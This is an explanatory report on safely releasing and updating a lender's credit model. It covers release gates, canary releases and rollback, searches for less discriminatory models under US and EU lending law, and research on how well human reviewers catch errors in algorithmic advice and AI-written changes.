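Several other proposals from 2026 try to limit the errors of a system that keeps changing. Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with a rule modelled on one of them, PACE, which tests every candidate at the 5% level. With 2,000 test cases, this rule made four false promotions out of 193 and gained 6.45 points. A stricter rule, which divided the 5% equally among all 1,600 tests a run could contain, made no false promotions but gained only 2.35 points because it accepted very few candidates.

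Developers can avoid reusing test data by generating new data for each update. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) does this for AI systems that analyse experiments, such as trials of whether a drug is equivalent to an existing one. Its method, continual validation, simulates experiments in which a positive finding would be wrong and counts how often a new version produces one. Later updates get smaller shares of a fixed lifetime error budget. The target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%. In two examples, versions released without validation reached 9.8% and 18.3%, while validated versions stayed at or below 4.5%. The validated versions' power to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what the best valid updates would have achieved.

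The lender cannot simulate borrowers well enough to certify a credit model this way, but it can use simulation to test its gate. For example, it could build artificial loan records with a known link between income and default, create hundreds of candidates no better than the incumbent, and count how many the gate accepts.

A gate also needs to protect abilities that the main score does not cover. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an update must improve at least one main measure by a worthwhile amount without losing more than a set amount on any protected measure. For the lender, a protected measure might be how well the model ranks self-employed borrowers. The gate compares each update's protected measures with those of a fixed reference version. Before people replace the reference, they compare the new one with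 the old, so that the permitted losses stay on record. Lonkar has tested the scheme only in a statistical simulation, not on a real system.

### Releasing in stages

Lonkar puts a limited live trial after the statistical tests because an update can pass them and still fail under real conditions, for instance when many requests arrive at once. The tests are still needed because a small release limits the damage from a bad comparison but doesn't correct it. The lender could release a new version in two stages, with software ready to restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

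First, the candidate can score every live application alongside the incumbent, while the lender uses only the incumbent's scores to make decisions. In two weeks the lender would collect about 3,800 pairs of scores. The trial would reveal crashes, missing fields, slow responses and inputs in the wrong units. It would also show which applicants would get a different decision under the candidate. If 6% would, a credit expert could read all of those cases, about 230.

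A silent run provides very little information about repayment. The lender will learn in a year what happened to borrowers whom the incumbent accepted and the candidate would have rejected, but it will never learn how applicants whom only the candidate would have accepted would have repaid. A silent run also can't show how people respond to the new version's decisions, such as a higher interest rate.

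Next, the candidate can decide a small share of applications, often called a canary release. The lender should assign applicants at random, because the results would be hard to interpret if the candidate handled only one partner website or only weekends. Suppose the candidate decides a tenth of applications for one quarter and makes 1,500 loans, while the incumbent makes 13,500. If the candidate's default rate is 6% instead of 5%, a standard test will detect the difference only about half the time, and only after the loans have come due. A group that makes up 2% of applicants would have about 50 people in the trial, too few to judge whether the model treats them well.

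Giving a new version only a small share of applications limits the damage from some faults much better than from others. The formatting error that inflated recorded incomes raised the approval rate to 75%. If the new version handled every application, that jump would stand out within a day, after about 41 extra loans. If it handled a tenth of them, the same evidence would take ten days to collect, and the lender would still have made about 41 extra loans. A small share helps more with errors that show up only in defaults, because the wait for repayment results is the same however many loans the version makes.

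Some problems appear only once a new version is fully deployed. Suppose the version underestimates a certain kind of risk. Brokers who send customers to several lenders may not notice while it decides only a small share of one lender's applications. Once it decides all of them, brokers may start sending customers with that risk to that lender.

Checking the trial too often brings back the problem of repeated testing. If the lender checks the accumulating results ten times and stops as soon as a test at the 5% level shows a difference, the chance of a false alarm or a false success rises to about 19%. The lender should fix the dates of its checks in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

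With automatic rollback, software restores the previous version when a monitored number crosses a limit. This works best for signals that arrive quickly, such as failed requests, missing scores or a sudden change in the approval rate. It works less well for missed payments, because even a missed first payment takes a month or more to appear.

If a data feed breaks, both versions may go wrong, and switching between them will not help. During a canary release, the software can check the approval rate among applicants whom the incumbent scored. If that rate has also jumped, the cause probably lies outside the new version, and the software should alert a person instead of switching back and forth.

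As Lonkar points out, rollback restores the earlier configuration but cannot undo what the system has already done. For instance, applicants whom the faulty version wrongly rejected may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The faulty version's decisions also shape the records that the lender will use for later training, so the lender should store the version number with every decision.

The old version must also still work. If the application form has changed since the last release, the old version may need an input that the lender no longer collects. The lender can check this by keeping the old version running after each release without acting on its outputs. The check also shows how much the two versions' outputs differ, which matters if a fault appears late. Nine months after a release, restoring the old version means lending on the basis of much older records. A person should decide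 whether that is safer than keeping the faulty version with a tighter approval cut-off until a repair is ready.

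## Repairing unfair results: what a search can find and what people must choose

A candidate model can pass every test in the lender's release gate and still reject many more creditworthy applicants from one group than from another. To repair this, the lender chooses the groups and a measure, detects a gap, looks for its cause, generates alternative models, picks one and checks that the improvement lasts. Software is good at the counting and searching, but people have to choose the measure and the final model, partly for mathematical reasons.

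### Choosing groups and a measure

The lender first needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses. They have no comparable method for disability. One engineer said that firms mostly test for race and sex because they believe this satisfies regulators, although the law protects other characteristics too.

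Wrong guesses about who belongs to a group make the gap in approval rates look smaller than it is. Suppose the lender approves 60% of a minority group and 70% of everyone else. If 30% of the people it places in the group don't belong there, and 5% of the people it leaves out do belong, the measured rates will be about 63% and 69.5%, so the 10-point gap will look like 6.5 points.

The simplest measure compares approval rates. Other measures compare mistakes, treating each rejection as a prediction of default. The false positive rate is the share of people who would have repaid whom the model rejects. The miss rate is the share of defaulters whom it accepts, and precision is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted. Ideally all three would be the same in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an identity that rules this out for imperfect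 models when groups default at different rates:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that would default. For example, a model might have a precision of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, one with a base rate of 10% and the other 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
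| Applicants who would default | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, rejected | 60 | 120 |
| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, rejected | 60 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

The model rejects creditworthy people in group B more than twice as often as in group A. To lower group B's rate to 6.7%, the lender could reject only 53 of the group's 800 creditworthy applicants. If precision stayed at 50%, it could also reject only 53 of the group's 200 defaulters, and the miss rate, the share of defaulters it approves, would rise from 40% to 73%. Keeping the miss rate at 40% would require 69% precision in group B, which takes a better model.

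People must choose which of these measures to equalise, because an optimiser can't compare models without one. Combining the measures into one score doesn't remove the choice, since somebody has to set the weights. The choice is also expensive. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, applied several rules to US credit scores from 2003 and calculated how much of the maximum possible profit a lender would keep under each.

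| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every racial group | 92.8% |
| The same, and people who would default also have equal chances | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Software that picked the most profitable rule would choose a single cut-off, regardless of its effect on the groups. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts and colleagues (2024) reviewed tools that optimise accuracy and fairness together. They concluded that fairness cannot be automated, though such tools can help the people responsible for it.

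Lenders don't always treat this as a choice of values. Many of the lenders Black and colleagues heard about compare approval rates. One institution instead compared each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the historical differences between groups. The model in the example could pass that test while rejecting creditworthy people in group B at twice the rate.

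The lender also can't observe its own false positive rate, which depends on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether a fairer, equally accurate model exists when outcomes are known only for some people. Such a test needs assumptions to make up for the missing outcomes, and the lender should have someone who understands lending check those assumptions.

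### Telling a gap from noise

A common fairness alert triggers when one group's approval rate falls below 80% of another's. The threshold comes from hiring guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. It is easy to automate but works badly for small groups.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of one group's applicants in the long run and 70% of everyone else, for a true ratio of 0.86. If 200 members of the group apply in a quarter, chance can easily move the group's observed approval rate anywhere between 53% and 67%, and the ratio anywhere between 0.76 and 0.95. The ratio falls below 0.8 and triggers a false alarm in about one quarter out of eight, so the chance of at least one false alarm in two years of quarterly checks is about 65%. If the group's true approval rate were 54%, for a ratio of 0.77, a quarterly check would fail to raise an alarm more than 25% of the time.

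Pooling four quarters of data reduces the chance of a false alarm in a single check to about 1%, but the lender has to wait a year. As with drift alarms, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant when the groups are large. According to Black and colleagues, lenders therefore look for gaps that are both statistically and practically significant. Software can calculate statistical significance, but people have to decide how large a gap matters.

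The alarm should open an investigation rather than trigger a repair automatically. An automatic repair would sometimes change the lender's model in response to noise, and the next quarter's figures would probably improve even if the change had done nothing.

### Finding the cause

The same 10-point gap can have different causes. The outcome records may be wrong, as when the lender's collections department offered new payment schedules only to salaried borrowers, which hid their defaults. If one ethnic group contains more self-employed people, that policy creates a gap between ethnic groups even though nobody considered ethnicity. The lender may have too few records from a group for the model to separate its good risks from its bad ones. Or an input may mostly track where members of the group live.

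Sometimes the cause lies outside the model. Suppose the gap falls from ten points to four when software reruns last year's applications without the lender's minimum-income rule. The rule then accounts for six points, which a new model would not remove. Or the group may really default more often, perhaps because its members earn less or have less secure jobs. In that case the predictions are right, and the lender has to decide whether to accept more risk to lend to them.

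Software can measure how much each input contributes to a gap, but the lender has to decide whether the input belongs in the model. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Green inputs have a clear and defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are banned. Reviewers rely partly on intuition about what is relevant to creditworthiness.

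In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) tested eight automated model-building tools on hiring data and found that they mostly left users to detect and fix bias themselves. Most showed only final fairness figures, or none, and didn't explain what had caused a gap. The tools also did little to reveal inputs that stood in for a protected characteristic.

### Three places to make a repair

The lender can change the data, the training objective or the decision threshold.

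Changing the data can mean correcting outcomes, collecting more records, removing an input or giving some records more weight. Suppose the training set holds 8,000 loans to group A, of which 10% defaulted, and 2,000 to group B, of which 20% did. The overall default rate is 12%. If each default in group B counts as 0.6 of a loan and each repaid loan as 1.1, the group's weighted default rate is also 12%. Weights of 1.2 and 0.98 do the same for group A. If the recorded difference came from the collections policy, reweighting moves the model closer to the truth. If group B really defaults twice as often, the model will tend to understate its risk. The calculation is identical in both cases, so software without information about the cause can't determine whether reweighting corrects an error or introduces one.

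The lender can also change what training minimises, for example to

prediction error + λ × gap between groups.

The number λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for a smaller gap. If error and the gap are both measured in percentage points, λ = 0.2 allows up to 0.2 points more error to close the gap by one point. Software can train a model for each of many values of λ, but it gives no basis for choosing one. A more elaborate version trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's outputs, and trains the first model to make those predictions less accurate. An engineer who had used a related method told Black and colleagues that it had far more effect than removing inputs.

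Changing the threshold is the quickest repair because it needs no retraining. The lender might accept predicted risks of up to 10% in group A and 12% in group B. But two applicants with the same predicted risk of 11% would get different decisions because of their group. US law treats that much more severely than a gap in overall results.

Evidence is mixed on how much such repairs reduce profit or accuracy. The profit figures from Hardt and his co-authors suggest that the loss can be large. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) adjusted selections by group in settings such as education, mental health and housing safety, and lost almost no accuracy. In their settings, an agency with limited resources chose a fixed number of people to help, whereas a lender loses money on each bad loan. The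 lender can't assume that either result applies to its own applicants, so it has to measure the loss itself.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about thousands of applicants, so the gaps between groups can differ too. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that unless a firm already has the model with the smallest gap among those of equal accuracy, a less discriminatory one exists, and the firm can almost certainly find one with some effort.

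Most of the lenders interviewed search only by removing one input, retraining, checking the gap, and putting the input back before trying the next. This works poorly with complex models, because the remaining inputs often carry the same information. A few firms train thousands of candidates with different settings and inputs, and pick the fairest among those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across different families of models as well, since a linear model and a large set of decision trees may be equally accurate for different reasons.

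*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) treats the search for a fairer linear model as an exact optimisation problem with fixed limits on performance. The method either returns a fairer model or certifies that no linear model on that data meets the limits with a smaller gap. The certificate doesn't cover other kinds of model or inputs the lender never collected.

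Suppose the hypothetical lender runs a large search. One group makes up 10,000 of its 100,000 applicants, it still approves 60% of applicants overall, and each default costs $5,000. The search might leave it with these options:

| Model | Default rate | Ratio of approval rates | Approved from the group | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 5.0% | 0.80 | 4,900 | None |
| Candidate 1 | 5.0% | 0.84 | 5,120 | None |
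| Candidate 2 | 5.1% | 0.88 | 5,340 | $300,000 |
| Candidate 3 | 5.5% | 0.95 | 5,730 | $1.5 million |

Software can discard the incumbent, because Candidate 1 has a smaller gap at the same cost. It can also calculate that moving from Candidate 1 to Candidate 2 costs about $1,400 for each additional approval in the group, and that moving from Candidate 2 to Candidate 3 costs about $3,100 for each. A person must decide whether the additional approvals are worth that cost. That person must also consider the effect on everyone else, because with a fixed approval rate each additional approval in the group means a rejection outside it.

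The business side usually decides how much loss of performance to tolerate, and Black and colleagues found that it nearly always does so case by case. Some firms tolerated none. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from others, because the original scored 0.50. The same vendor asked why firms let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet reject a smaller loss that would reduce a disparity. That is a fair question, and the lender could answer it by fixing a single tolerance before it sees the candidates. The law does not set a numerical tolerance. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that courts and regulators have variously asked for alternatives that are "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or that serve the same purpose.

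The lender also has to decide when to stop searching. Suppose the approval ratios of equally accurate models vary around an average with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 10 models will then typically beat the average by 0.03, the best of 100 by 0.05 and the best of 1,000 by 0.065, so each tenfold increase in computing adds less. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) turns this into a stopping rule, under which a firm keeps training models only while the expected reduction in disparity is large enough to be worthwhile. Someone still has to decide how large that is, but the rule lets the firm show a court or regulator how little a longer search would probably have gained.

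### Models that only look fair

When a search compares many candidate models, one can look fair by chance, just as one can score best by chance. This risk is fairly small for approval rates, because the lender can compute them for every applicant without waiting for repayments. Error rates are much noisier. If a group has 150 defaulters among the test loans, chance typically moves its measured miss rate by about four percentage points either way.

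Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the term *D-hacking* for a search that ends with a model that only looks fair, by analogy with researchers who try analyses until one is statistically significant. This can happen by accident. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found that many repair methods gave noticeably different results when the researchers split the same data differently into training and test sets. The release gate should therefore measure both the fairness gap and accuracy on fresh data.

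Once outcomes are known, anyone can construct an alternative model that approves exactly those members of a group who repaid, but it would be useless for new applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) therefore argues that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model can't work, and that the legal test has to depend on what a firm could reasonably have found.

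A model can also improve its ratio while harming the group. The lender could raise the ratio from 0.80 to 0.84 by approving 220 rejected members of the group at random. More of them would default than if the lender had chosen carefully, which would damage their credit records, and the next version of the model, trained on those defaults, would score the group as riskier. To prevent this, the release gate can require that a candidate rank borrowers within each group at least as well as the incumbent does. It should also check combinations of groups, because a model can close the gaps for women and for an ethnic minority while getting worse for women in that minority. One engineer described testing across a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups, where improving one cell can worsen another.

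Some searches are mainly for show. An engineer told Black and colleagues that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator, and that this is very different from wanting to find a better model. Automation makes this easier. A lender could log 5,000 rejected alternatives that are all minor variations on a model it had already decided to keep.

The lender's internal barriers can also make repairs harder. Many US firms keep data on race away from the people who build models, so that nobody can use it as an input. An engineer described developers who were told to change a model but couldn't see the analysis that had found the problem. Software can help by holding the data and showing developers only a bias score. One institution does this but limits how often developers can run the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out demographic information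 from the scores. The limit also makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

After release, the lender learns within weeks whether the approval ratio has held. A year later, it can use the old model's silent scores to identify the people whom only the new model approved and check how they have repaid. The next retraining is a bigger threat to the repair, because a quarterly refit that optimises only for accuracy may bring back the old gap. The change plan should therefore include a fairness measure and a pass mark for it, both set by people, and each refit should repeat the search within those limits.

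### Disparate impact in US lending

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) describes the usual three-step test for disparate impact. The claimant first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would have met the same need, and an automated search can look for such a practice.

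For consumer loans the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. From 1977 Regulation B, which implements the Act, allowed disparate-impact claims under an "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, reversed this on 22 April 2026 in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. Under the new text, the Act does not provide for an effects test. A lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

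The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA has no language about consequences like the phrase "otherwise adversely affect" in other civil rights laws. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics pointed out that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, and that the Supreme Court used the same words when it recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. They also cited the expectation in a 1976 Senate report that courts and agencies would look at the effects of a lender's practices. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows such claims and two have assumed so without deciding, though the agency considers the courts' reasoning thin. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

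The rule has been in force since 21 July 2026. Two non-profit groups and two companies sued over it in May. One of the companies, SolasAI, sells software for reducing bias in credit models. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

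Other federal agencies have also moved away from disparate impact. ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026) reports that two of the main bank supervisors have dropped it from their examinations. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing such claims in August. This matters because the people Black and colleagues interviewed, before most of these changes, said that examinations drove their work far more than lawsuits did. One said the firm wouldn't do the review at all without the legal risk.

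A lender that stopped testing now would still take a risk. An agency's rule doesn't settle what the statute means, and applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a court in 2031 could judge a model the lender used in 2026. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to disparate-impact protections. Housing loans come under the separate Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its own disparate-impact rules, but doing so wouldn't change that ruling. The Fair Housing Act also covers home-improvement loans, so some of the lender's personal loans might fall under it.

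### Using protected data in the EU

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination by race or sex in the supply of services, including credit, unless the lender has a legitimate aim and pursues it by appropriate and necessary means. Lenders in the EU therefore have a clear reason to test for gaps in results between groups, but they may lack the data. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and health more tightly than data on sex or age, so a lender can check its results for women much more easily than its results for an ethnic minority.

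The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, process these sensitive kinds of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be adequate, restrict access, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. An automated repair system that kept every applicant's ethnicity indefinitely in case it needed to retrain would be hard to reconcile with those conditions.

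The law may let a firm measure a gap between groups without letting it use the group characteristic in decisions. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even where the statistics supported the difference. A lender that set different cut-offs for men and women would face a similar objection.

### A duty, a help or an offence

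The case for a duty to search is that searching costs little and the harm is avoidable. If Candidate 1 costs the lender nothing and approves 220 more people from a disadvantaged group, the lender has no business reason to prefer the incumbent. The lender holds the data, so it can search for such a model more easily than a claimant can. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) proposes a way for claimants with little data or computing power to estimate whether such a model exists.

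The main objection to repair is that it can itself be discrimination. The CFPB argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance results by race and so to treat similar people differently, which raises constitutional concerns. Its critics replied that it had given no example of a lender doing this, and that credit isn't a contest for a limited number of places. The second point is stronger for a lender that approves everyone below a fixed risk limit than for one that always approves the best 60% of applicants, where the 220 additional approvals in one group displace 220 people outside it.

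Whether a repair is lawful may depend on how it uses group data. Separate cut-offs apply a different rule to each group, whereas a search can compare models that never receive an applicant's race and then apply the chosen model to everyone. The legal question is whether choosing a model because of its results for a racial group counts as treating individual applicants by race. In the interviews, lawyers at one firm accepted a search of this kind because it used group data only to score models after training. A compliance lawyer at another bank thought that lenders couldn't directly use demographic data in building a model at all. Black and colleagues disagree that any such use is unlawful, but lenders that believe it is keep using weaker methods. The CFPB didn't clear this up when commenters asked it to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance,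 and it declined to add anything to the rule.

Repairs are easiest to defend when there is a reason for them beyond the gap itself. Correcting the default records that the collections policy distorted, for example, would make the model more accurate even if nobody had looked at ethnicity. The hardest to defend is a program that replaces the model whenever a racial approval ratio drops below 0.8. Its log would be evidence in a disparate-treatment case that the lender changed its model because of race, and would suggest in a disparate-impact case that nobody had checked what caused the gap or whether the replacement was the best one available.

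## Designing human review that catches errors

Many of the lender's safeguards end with a person reviewing the evidence and deciding what to do. This review is worthwhile only if it improves the decisions. To find out whether it does, an organisation would have to compare decisions made by the software alone, by the person alone, and by the person with the software's advice.

Few studies make all three comparisons. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a field experiment in which a US judge saw risk scores for some arrested people but not others before deciding whether to require cash bail. The scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The algorithm never decided a case alone, which makes it harder to tell whether the judge was improving on the algorithm's decisions.

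### Advice about a single case

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 1,156 people to predict whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, and another 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. The participants were members of the public on an online work platform, not judges or loan officers. Each judged 40 real cases and earned more for accurate predictions. A prediction scored 1 minus the square of its error, so someone who gave a 30% risk to a borrower who defaulted scored 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

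| What participants saw | Average score, pretrial release | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The algorithm's prediction, after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm's prediction, then the true outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The algorithm's advice helped people, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. In every condition, they failed to tell how accurate the algorithm was. Explanations of its predictions didn't improve their scores, and learning the true outcomes made their predictions worse, because many started predicting 0% or 100%.

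When the algorithm predicted a higher risk than people working without it did, participants gave its prediction about half the weight in their answer for Black defendants and about an eighth for white defendants. This gap was much smaller among participants who made their own prediction first.

These participants had little to add because they had almost the same information as the algorithm. A loan officer who knows that a local factory is about to close has more to add. So a reviewer needs information that the model lacks and time to look at its output.

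Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found signs of both. The researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some participants had no AI advice, some had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

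The warning didn't change how closely participants followed the advice. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The fairer system removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans, while the discriminatory one turned the results against women and Italians. But even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. In later interviews, some said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

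Human review sometimes works. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention British child welfare experts who corrected faulty algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even after an explanation of how it worked. Results vary so much between settings that the lender would have to test its own reviewers.

### Approving a change

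All of this evidence concerns single decisions about people. Much less research examines how well people judge a new version of a model. The nearest substitute is research on code review, in which a colleague checks a programmer's proposed change to a program before it goes live. An AI now often writes the change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026 the number of proposed changes had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved the extra ones without comment.

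The share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise. Losing the comments may have done little harm, or the harm may take other forms. He and colleagues point out that their measures don't capture defects, outages or hard-to-maintain code. The result offers a lender little reassurance, because a bad credit model can look fine for a year.

Reviewers are also commenting less on code in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined such projects at 224 organisations. By mid-2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes as they had on code in early 2024, before AI agents were common. On other changes, they wrote 46% as many.

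Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence for these changes. If they were still unsure about a change, 44% would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19% if a colleague had.

Reviewers may not act on their intentions when they have a long queue, though, and those intentions may not affect decisions much anyway. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

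Approving a retrained model is probably harder than approving code. A reviewer can read a changed line of code, but a new credit model may differ from the old one in thousands of parameters that mean nothing individually. The reviewer therefore has to judge the model by its test results and its decisions on particular applicants.

Most updates are also harmless, which makes the harmful ones easier to miss. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a validation report is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 30 good updates in a row may well look less carefully at the next one.

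### Four hundred updates a year

The hypothetical lender releases at most four new versions a year, so if 5% of proposed updates were harmful, its reviewer would see about one harmful update every five years. A bank that proposes a new version of each of its 100 models every quarter would have 400 proposed updates a year, 20 of them harmful at the same rate. Suppose its reviewer spends three hours on each update, catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the rest.

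The reviewer catches 12 harmful updates, misses eight and blocks 38 good ones. This takes 1,200 hours, or about three-quarters of a full-time job. At $150 an hour, the bank pays $15,000 for each harmful update it stops. The reviewer also blocks about three good updates for every harmful one, so even before staff costs, the review is worthwhile only if a harmful update costs the bank more than about three times what a good one is worth.

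The bank could instead have software escalate 60 updates to the reviewer, who would also check a random 40 of the other 340. The result depends mainly on how many of the 20 harmful updates are among the 60. The table assumes that spending nine hours rather than three on an escalated update raises the reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 85%.

| Arrangement | Harmful updates caught | Harmful updates missed | Good updates blocked | Hours |
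|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 400 for three hours each | 12 | 8 | 38 | 1,200 |
| Escalation finds 14 harmful updates; three hours each | 9 | 11 | 9 | 300 |
| Escalation finds 14; nine hours each | 12 | 8 | 9 | 660 |
| Escalation finds 5; nine hours each | 5 | 15 | 9 | 660 |

With good escalation and more time per case, the bank catches as many harmful updates as before in about half the hours and blocks far fewer good ones. If the extra time didn't make the reviewer any better, the bank would have to escalate all 20 harmful updates to do as well as a full review.

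Poor escalation is dangerous partly because the review process can still appear to work well. In the last row, the reviewer stops about four of the five harmful updates that are escalated, but 15 others are never escalated. Only the random sample can reveal those, and with just 40 updates in the sample, the reviewer would have about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong in it all year. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful update, the bank would have to sample about 100, which would take another 180 hours.

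Bodkin and colleagues make a similar calculation for audits of AI research. If 5% of projects would fail an audit and the auditor recognises every failure, 45 randomly chosen audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who missed 40% of failures would need 76 audits for the same chance.

### What should trigger a review

Escalation based only on test scores would miss the candidate that learned from the lender's hidden defaults, because it passed every test. The bank needs to have people review the updates that its software is bad at judging, which may not be the ones that trigger alerts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) takes this approach to code, testing AI reviewers to find the kinds of change in which they miss bugs, so that companies know where to assign human reviewers.

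The bank could go back over its past harmful updates and ask what anyone knew at the time that would have picked them out. It might decide to escalate an update when:

- another department has changed something that affects the data, such as a collections policy, an application form or a supplier;
- the update would change the decision for more than a set share of applicants, or widen a gap between groups;
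- two validation methods disagree;
- the change is unusually large or complex;
- nobody has examined the model closely for a year.

The first of these depends on people sharing information, so the collections department should be required to report its changes to the reviewers. Given the result of Singh's experiment, the reviewer should also be able to send back a large change and ask for it in smaller pieces.

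Developers shouldn't set the triggers, and the triggers should count changes cumulatively, like the limits in the lender's change plan.

### What the reviewer sees first

Participants in Green and Chen's experiment did best when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. The improvement was small, and part of it seems to have come from people learning to predict better by seeing the algorithm's answers to earlier cases. But it appeared in both settings, and making the initial prediction took only a little extra time.

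An AI's findings can also steer a reviewer towards minor problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

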